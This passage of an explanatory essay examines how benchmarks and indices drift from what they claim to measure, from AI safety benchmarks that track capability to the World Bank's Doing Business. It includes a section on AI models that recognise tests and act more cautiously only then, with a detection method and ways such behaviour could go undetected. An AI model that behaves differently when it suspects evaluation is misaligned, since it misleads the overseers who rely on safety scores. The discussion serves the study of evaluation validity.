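A safety benchmark can also go wrong by measuring how capable a model is rather than how safe it is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in a few dozen tests. They titled their paper *Safetywashing*, their word for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose dashboard supplies some of the evidence for the AI Safety Index's company grades.

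They first gave each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, and took each model's value on this sum as its capability score. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

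The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, about what the average correlation of 0.675 between them implies. If every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + (b − 1)r)/b, which is 70% when b is 12 and r is 0.675.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, scoring it so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

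ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.888 |
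| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Absence of social bias | 0.768 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers people prefer | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.332 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Absence of social bias | −0.373 |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.668 |
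| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

### Objections to the method

A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods, which makes users safer from that harm. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, but they argue that these problems will shrink anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ones that won't. That is a reasonable way to decide where to spend effort, but a customer who wants to know whether a model tells the truth doesn't need truthfulness to be independent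 of capability.

The two extremes are also less surprising than they look. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers have used in experiments on supervising AI, and few people would take a high score on it as a sign that a model is safe. WMDP tests knowledge of dangerous subjects and rates models as safer the less they know, so a weak model will look safe whatever its developer does. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP unlikely to mislead, because a developer can't raise the score by making its model more capable. However, capability predicts the ranking almost as well as it does for QuALITY, with more capable models tending to rank lower.

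The weaker correlations are uncertain because the sample had only 26 models. If capability and a safety score were unrelated, chance would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Correlations near 0.9 are too large to explain this way, but the 0.332 for Discrim-Eval could easily be due to chance. The effective sample is even smaller because models from the same developer resemble one another.

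### Newer tests of the claim

Desai and colleagues tested the claim with more models and benchmarks, and partly confirmed it. After leaving out eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, they found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. More capable models did worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which surveys 40 benchmarks, also reports early signs in several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

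The clearest case of a wrong label is the accuracy score on BBQ, one of the tests behind the AI Safety Index's grades. It agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model or one that reasons badly might answer "John", and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy was often the only measure of bias developers reported for recent commercial models.

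Other results suggest that capability is only part of the problem. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77). An average over all eight benchmarks would therefore not show whether a model was careful or just unhelpful.

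The groups might partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored, not only the subjects they are named after. The four benchmarks in the refusal group all used a language model to judge the answers. The two in the contextual harm group were the only ones that searched the answers for set phrases, and the two in the truthfulness group used other kinds of automatic scorer. Desai and colleagues give some reason to suspect that scoring methods matter. In their analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, the use of an AI judge was a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks agreed than a shared subject was.

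The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group of independent researchers, examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model labels correctly. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

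Models' F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. Both measures are calculated from the same answers, so whether R-Judge "tracks capability" depends on how the answers are scored.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. They found an apparent trade-off between clearing safe records and refusing harmful tasks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02).

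### What benchmark makers check

Few benchmark makers run checks of this kind before publishing. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

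The source of a benchmark's tasks can limit what its scores mean. Some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on such problems and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

These percentages describe what articles reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never checked. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when two of them read the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even on a generous reading, though, many benchmarks have no justification for claiming to measure what their names say.

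Safety is hard to score as well as to define. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% score each item only as pass or fail, ignoring severity. On such a benchmark, a model that insults ten users in a thousand would score worse than one that helps a single user make a weapon.

### Models that notice the test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. To examine this, researchers have mixed records of tests with records of ordinary use and asked models to tell them apart. Leading models do clearly better than chance but make many mistakes. Developers have also found models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test.

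Neither method reliably measures how often models recognize a test in ordinary benchmark runs. A model may suspect a test only because it was asked about one, and it can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test changes a model's safety score only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose model A refuses 80% of harmful requests in ordinary use but every request that it recognises as a test. If it recognises half of the test items, it will score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. Model B refuses 85% of harmful requests everywhere and scores 85%. A therefore ranks above B, although B is safer in ordinary use. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, safety scores could also rise with capability even when behaviour in ordinary use is no safer. Researchers can estimate the effect by giving a model the same requests with and without the signs of a test.

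Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect such behaviour from the answers alone. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, but in some runs this instruction covered only certain items. A model that is cautious only on selected items tends to pass some hard items while failing easier ones, which is statistically unlikely for an honest model. The method caught at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. If 5% of models behaved this way, only about 30% of the flagged models would be genuine cases, so a flag is a reason to investigate.

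The researchers had instructed these models to change their behaviour, and a model that did so without instructions might leave a fainter pattern. A model that became equally cautious on every item would leave no unusual pattern. An auditor would need to compare its score with an earlier one to catch it, and the comparison would not help if the model had recognised the earlier test too.

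## What the cases share, where they differ, and which remedies have been tried

A model that behaves better only when it recognises a test raises its score without becoming safer. A government can do much the same by shortening a procedure on paper while people wait as long as before. The cases differ more in how experts, money and publishers affect the scores.

In the table, "documented" means records or data show that the route operated in that case. "Argued" means the route has a plausible mechanism or partial evidence. "Absent" means the method makes the route unlikely or there is no good evidence of it so far.

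| Case | Echo effect | Resource effect | Response of the rated | Publisher effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption Perceptions Index | Argued: raters probably know earlier scores | Argued: investors read it | Argued: pressure from public comparison | Documented: old series kept on the website |
| Worldwide Governance Indicators | Argued: experts share sources | Argued: grants followed scores | Argued: Côte d'Ivoire's reforms | Absent: method revised, series recalculated |
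| Doing Business | Absent: questions about legal rules | Argued: a low rank deterred investors in an experiment | Documented: India's campaign | Documented: managers altered data |
| Democracy ratings | Argued: coders read reports of decline | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| National AI rankings | Argued: the OECD repeats a rank | Absent | Documented: Uzbekistan's target | Argued: Oxford Insights also works for governments |
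| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Absent: researchers check documents | Argued: customers ask about transparency | Documented: new disclosures | Argued: a headline trend across a series break |
| AI Safety Index | Argued: evidence from other scorecards | Absent | Argued: new policies also fit new laws | Argued: credit for answering the publisher |
| Chatbot Arena | Absent: voters don't see names | Argued: leaders receive more user data | Documented: Meta's special version of Llama 4 | Argued: it sells evaluations to developers |
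| SWE-bench Verified | Absent: fixed tests | Absent | Argued: training aimed at the test | Absent: OpenAI withdrew its support |

Responses by those being rated are documented most often, perhaps because they are the easiest to record. For example, a president's decree leaves a written record, but an expert's memory of last year's score does not. The best evidence for an echo, in which earlier scores influence later ones, comes from university rankings, which are outside these nine cases.

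Nobody has documented the resource effect from start to finish in any of these cases. Donors have used scores to allocate money, but no study shows that the money changed a country's later score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier research that a higher leaderboard rank goes with more commercial adoption. This is weak evidence, because a better model would probably gain both rank and customers anyway.

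### What makes a score easy to move

The cases don't clearly show that governments try hardest to raise a score when the most money depends on it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation tied grants of several hundred million dollars to a corruption score, yet the clearest campaigns to climb a ranking concerned Doing Business and the Oxford AI index, where much of the reward was reputation. This is probably because officials could see what would earn points, such as a new registration procedure, and change it within a year or two. A minister can't change foreign experts' opinions of the courts by order.

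The comparison isn't clean, because the grants were open only to poorer countries and Doing Business also affected funding. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside panel's review of the index, cites a draft evaluation that counted 681 World Bank lending projects connected with the indicators. Some projects used the index to justify the loan, and others had its indicators among their goals.

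Expert judgement and fixed tests have almost opposite weaknesses. Experts can score by reputation or become stricter without noticing, but they can recognise when a policy exists only on paper. A fixed test applies the same standard every year, but a remembered answer scores the same as a reasoned one.

Governments and AI companies also differ in how they can influence their scores. Governments can lobby a publisher they partly own, as several did with the World Bank, but they can't easily keep foreign experts from rating them. AI companies can withhold the information that graders need. Some are also Arena's paying customers, which gives them a kind of influence that no country has over V-Dem.

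Researchers could tell how far some scores had departed from practice only because they had another measure to compare them with. For Doing Business, that measure was firms' reports of their waiting times. No comparable measure exists for grand corruption or for a company's ability to control a future AI system, so scores for these could become less accurate for years without anyone being able to show it.

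### When a target produces work and when it produces gaming

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models how someone being scored divides a fixed amount of effort. The person puts it into whatever raises the score most. The evaluator sees only the indicators, so it can't reward real work directly.

Suppose a score has one indicator, and each unit of effort adds 3 points if spent on gaming or 2 if spent on real work. A ministry with ten units of effort can gain 30 points by gaming or 20 by working, so it puts all its effort into gaming. Attaching more money to the score doesn't help, because every point becomes more valuable and gaming still earns more of them.

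A second indicator can change whether gaming is the best strategy. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Each unit of effort spent cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score only, and each unit spent copying homework adds 3 to the homework score only. A unit of studying adds 2 points to each. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, a unit of cheating on the test adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points to the grade, while a unit of studying adds 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, so the student cheats. With equal weights, either form of cheating adds only 1.5 points and studying still adds 2, so the student studies. When points add up like this, studying is the best choice if each weight is between one third and two thirds.

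The balanced weights work because studying raises both scores, while cheating and copying each raise only one. They would fail if studying added just 1 point to each score. The student could then earn the same scores by spending a third of the effort on cheating and a third on copying, with a third left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no formula that rewards higher indicator values can make the student study. They also prove that whenever some formula of this kind can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. A publisher therefore can't fix a bad set of indicators by combining them with a more complex formula.

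This suggests that a publisher should look for indicators that all rise with real improvement but have to be gamed separately. For example, it can pair the legal time for a permit with the time firms say they waited, because a change that exists only on paper improves only the legal time. B-READY collects both kinds of evidence. The publisher can also stop rewarding a change beyond some point. Alfaro and colleagues report that the Doing Business team put a floor under its tax-rate indicator, so that countries no longer gained from having corporate taxes below that level.

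Real effort can also be misdirected. The panel reports that some governments resisted sound advice from the World Bank's own experts because it conflicted with the deregulation that raised index scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model can't correct this, because in it the evaluator decides which effort is valuable.

The model also assumes that the evaluator knows how many points each kind of effort adds and that those being rated respond perfectly. Publishers rarely have such figures. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by studying people who may not fully understand the scoring rule. That probably describes many governments better than it does AI developers, who can test hundreds of versions of a model.

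Some evidence from AI leaderboards fits the idea that effort goes where it gains most. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) finds that developers improve more in categories where they are behind their competitors. It uses data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models. But the paper's theoretical model treats all investment as building capability, so the finding can't show how much of the improvement was gaming. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) includes gaming in its model, where the benchmark's designer chooses how to test and developers then compete, knowing that they can inflate their scores.

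### Hidden and refreshed questions

Hiding the questions makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. Machine learning competitions often compromise by showing contestants their scores on some of the data while they work and basing the final ranking on a hidden set. But when questions are hidden, outsiders can't check them for faults. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a grammar and translation benchmark, keeps its test set private, publishes only sample questions and acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce. If OpenAI had kept SWE-bench Verified hidden, outsiders would have had little chance of finding its broken tasks.

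Test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer may keep them. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes earlier work on a cryptographic solution, which would test a model on hidden questions by computing with encrypted data.

There are signs that hidden tests have already leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on a musical harmony task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents. The task's hidden test checked four vocal ranges that the instructions didn't mention. When the researchers got the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. This suggests a leak, though the model might have learned the usual ranges from music textbooks. The paper's evidence on public material is stronger, because models reproduced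 whole benchmark questions and their reference answers.

Replacing questions limits the damage from a leak. LiveBench takes questions from recent competitions, papers and news and replaces about a sixth of them each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on what evidence developers need for claims of top performance. The whole set therefore changes in roughly six months. The makers have to keep writing questions, and they can no longer directly compare a score from January with one from August. They can restore the comparison by running an older model on the new questions, if its developer still offers that model.

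New questions can show how much models have overfitted to a public test set. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers recreated a test of school mathematics. It also describes how an AI agent with internet access can find the answer online during the test, a problem that new questions may not prevent.

New questions of the same kind also do not reveal that a model is good only at that kind of question. Bean and colleagues point out that models can become this narrow without bad faith. Developers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, and over time the techniques come to suit it.

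### Scoring the same year under both methods

When a publisher changes its method, it can score one edition under both the old method and the new one. Suppose a company scores 58 under the old method and 50 under the new one in the same year, then 54 under the new one a year later. Anyone who compares only the headline figures, 58 and 54, will think the company got worse. The double scoring shows that the change of method lowered the score by eight points and that the company then gained four.

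The World Bank recalculated every score in its governance indicators back to 1996. The Foundation Model Transparency Index changed 91 of its 100 indicators without publishing a comparison of scores under the old and new sets, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in its average score came from harder indicators.

Double scoring takes a lot of work for an index that changes often. The tax section of Doing Business alone went through nine revisions on six occasions, according to Alfaro and colleagues. Double scoring also does little good if politicians keep quoting the published ranks, as they did with Doing Business. And if new graders score the second edition, a difference in how strictly they grade can still be mistaken for a change in the company.

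### Ranges, tiers and tables without ranks

Publishers can show that close scores may differ only by chance. Transparency International publishes margins of error, and Arena shows a range of possible ranks for each model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes correcting top scores for the luck that helped put them at the top and grouping models into tiers. Adding tasks would also help, but under the paper's simplifying assumptions, halving the expected overstatement of the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks, or 2,000 for a 500-task benchmark.

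These methods account for chance, but most distortions in the nine cases have other causes. If experts share a mistake, the margins of error are too narrow. Strategic entries can also move ranks by more than sampling error would suggest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied the effect of adding ten copies of whichever existing model most helps a chosen one. One model rose from 19th to fourth, although gains of one to seven places were more typical. A range based only on the number of votes would not account for this effect.

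Ranges also don't remove the need for a decision. A donor with a pass mark still has to accept or reject a country whose range includes that mark, and tiers create new boundaries where a small change matters a lot.

Dropping the overall rank is a stronger remedy. A review recommended this for Doing Business in 2013, but the Bank kept the rank. Alfaro and colleagues repeated the recommendation in 2021, arguing that ranking countries invited outside interference and lowered the quality of debate. The Bank was understandably reluctant, since the rank had made the index famous. B-READY has no overall rank, but it is too new to show what difference that makes.

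### Publishing each reviewer's grades

V-Dem publishes its coders' individual answers, so outsiders can test whether the coders' standards have changed, while the AI Safety Index keeps its reviewers' grades confidential. Alfaro and colleagues wanted the World Bank to publish anonymised answers from each Doing Business contributor so others could reproduce the results.

The main risk is to the raters. NDTV quotes the panel's review of Doing Business as saying that World Bank staff believed officials in several countries had told contributors how to respond. The review added that fear of retaliation could influence answers even without such instructions. Removing names may not protect a rater in a country with few specialist lawyers, or on a panel of seven well-known AI experts. The Doing Business panel therefore also recommended using more contributors.

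Even where publication is safe, it may not reveal a change in standards that all the raters share.

### Who pays the publisher

According to BusinessWorld, the panel on Doing Business also said the World Bank should not score countries while charging them for advice on raising their scores, and noted that China and Saudi Arabia had bought such advice. Even the appearance that rankings are for sale can damage an index. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, wrote that the investigation confirmed a perception that paying the Bank helped a country's ranking. UNCTAD offered governments advice of its own, so it was not a neutral observer.

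Separating scores from advice would remove this conflict, but organisations would lose some income, as well as expertise that advisers and raters now share. It wouldn't have been enough at the World Bank, which would still have depended on money from the governments it rated. BusinessWorld also reports that an internal audit found management had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data, so staff needed protection from their own managers as well as from clients. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group records that the Bank announced the closure of Doing Business on 16 September 2021 and released the panel's report four days later. The Bank therefore never tried the proposed reforms on the index itself.

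Two California laws from September 2026 place partial limits on who may assess whom. One of them requires people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law to register from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. A similar rule would have made it hard for the World Bank to score reforms it had been paid to design. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

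CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) covers organisations that the state will recognise as expert in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious way of buying a good assessment, but an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Companies also don't have to hire an assessor. Neither law seems to cover a public ranking such as Arena's, so Arena can probably continue to sell evaluations to the developers it ranks.

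### Fixed end dates

A publisher could announce from the start that an index will end after, say, five editions unless a review finds that it still works. This would counter the publisher effect, because the index would end by default. None of the nine publishers appears to have done this, so there is no record of how well it works. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified only after an audit, and Doing Business ended after a scandal.

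The closest existing practice to setting an end date for an index is LiveBench's schedule, which removes each question after a limited time while the benchmark continues. Ending a whole index would do more harm, since it could interrupt a useful series. For example, household surveys like those in Antananarivo can detect a sudden change only if researchers keep repeating them.

### Checks against independent outcomes

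The most direct way to find drift is to compare a score with something it should predict, but publishers have often accepted weak evidence when making this comparison. The Doing Business website cited academic papers to support nine of its 11 indicators. Most of the papers showed that countries with better scores also had better outcomes at one point in time. Alfaro and colleagues found that only one examined whether outcomes improved when a country's score did, which a government planning a reform would want to know.

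Outcome checks cost more than asking a few experts, and they can also mislead. People may conceal bribes from interviewers, and ruling parties can keep losing elections at the same rate while press freedom declines. A check is most informative when its likely errors differ from those of the score. For example, two expert surveys of corruption may share a mistake that engineers digging up a road to inspect it would not make.

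If a publisher adds a measure of the outcome to the index, those being rated gain a reason to influence that measure too. For example, a household survey of bribery would probably become less reliable if people knew their country's aid depended on their answers.
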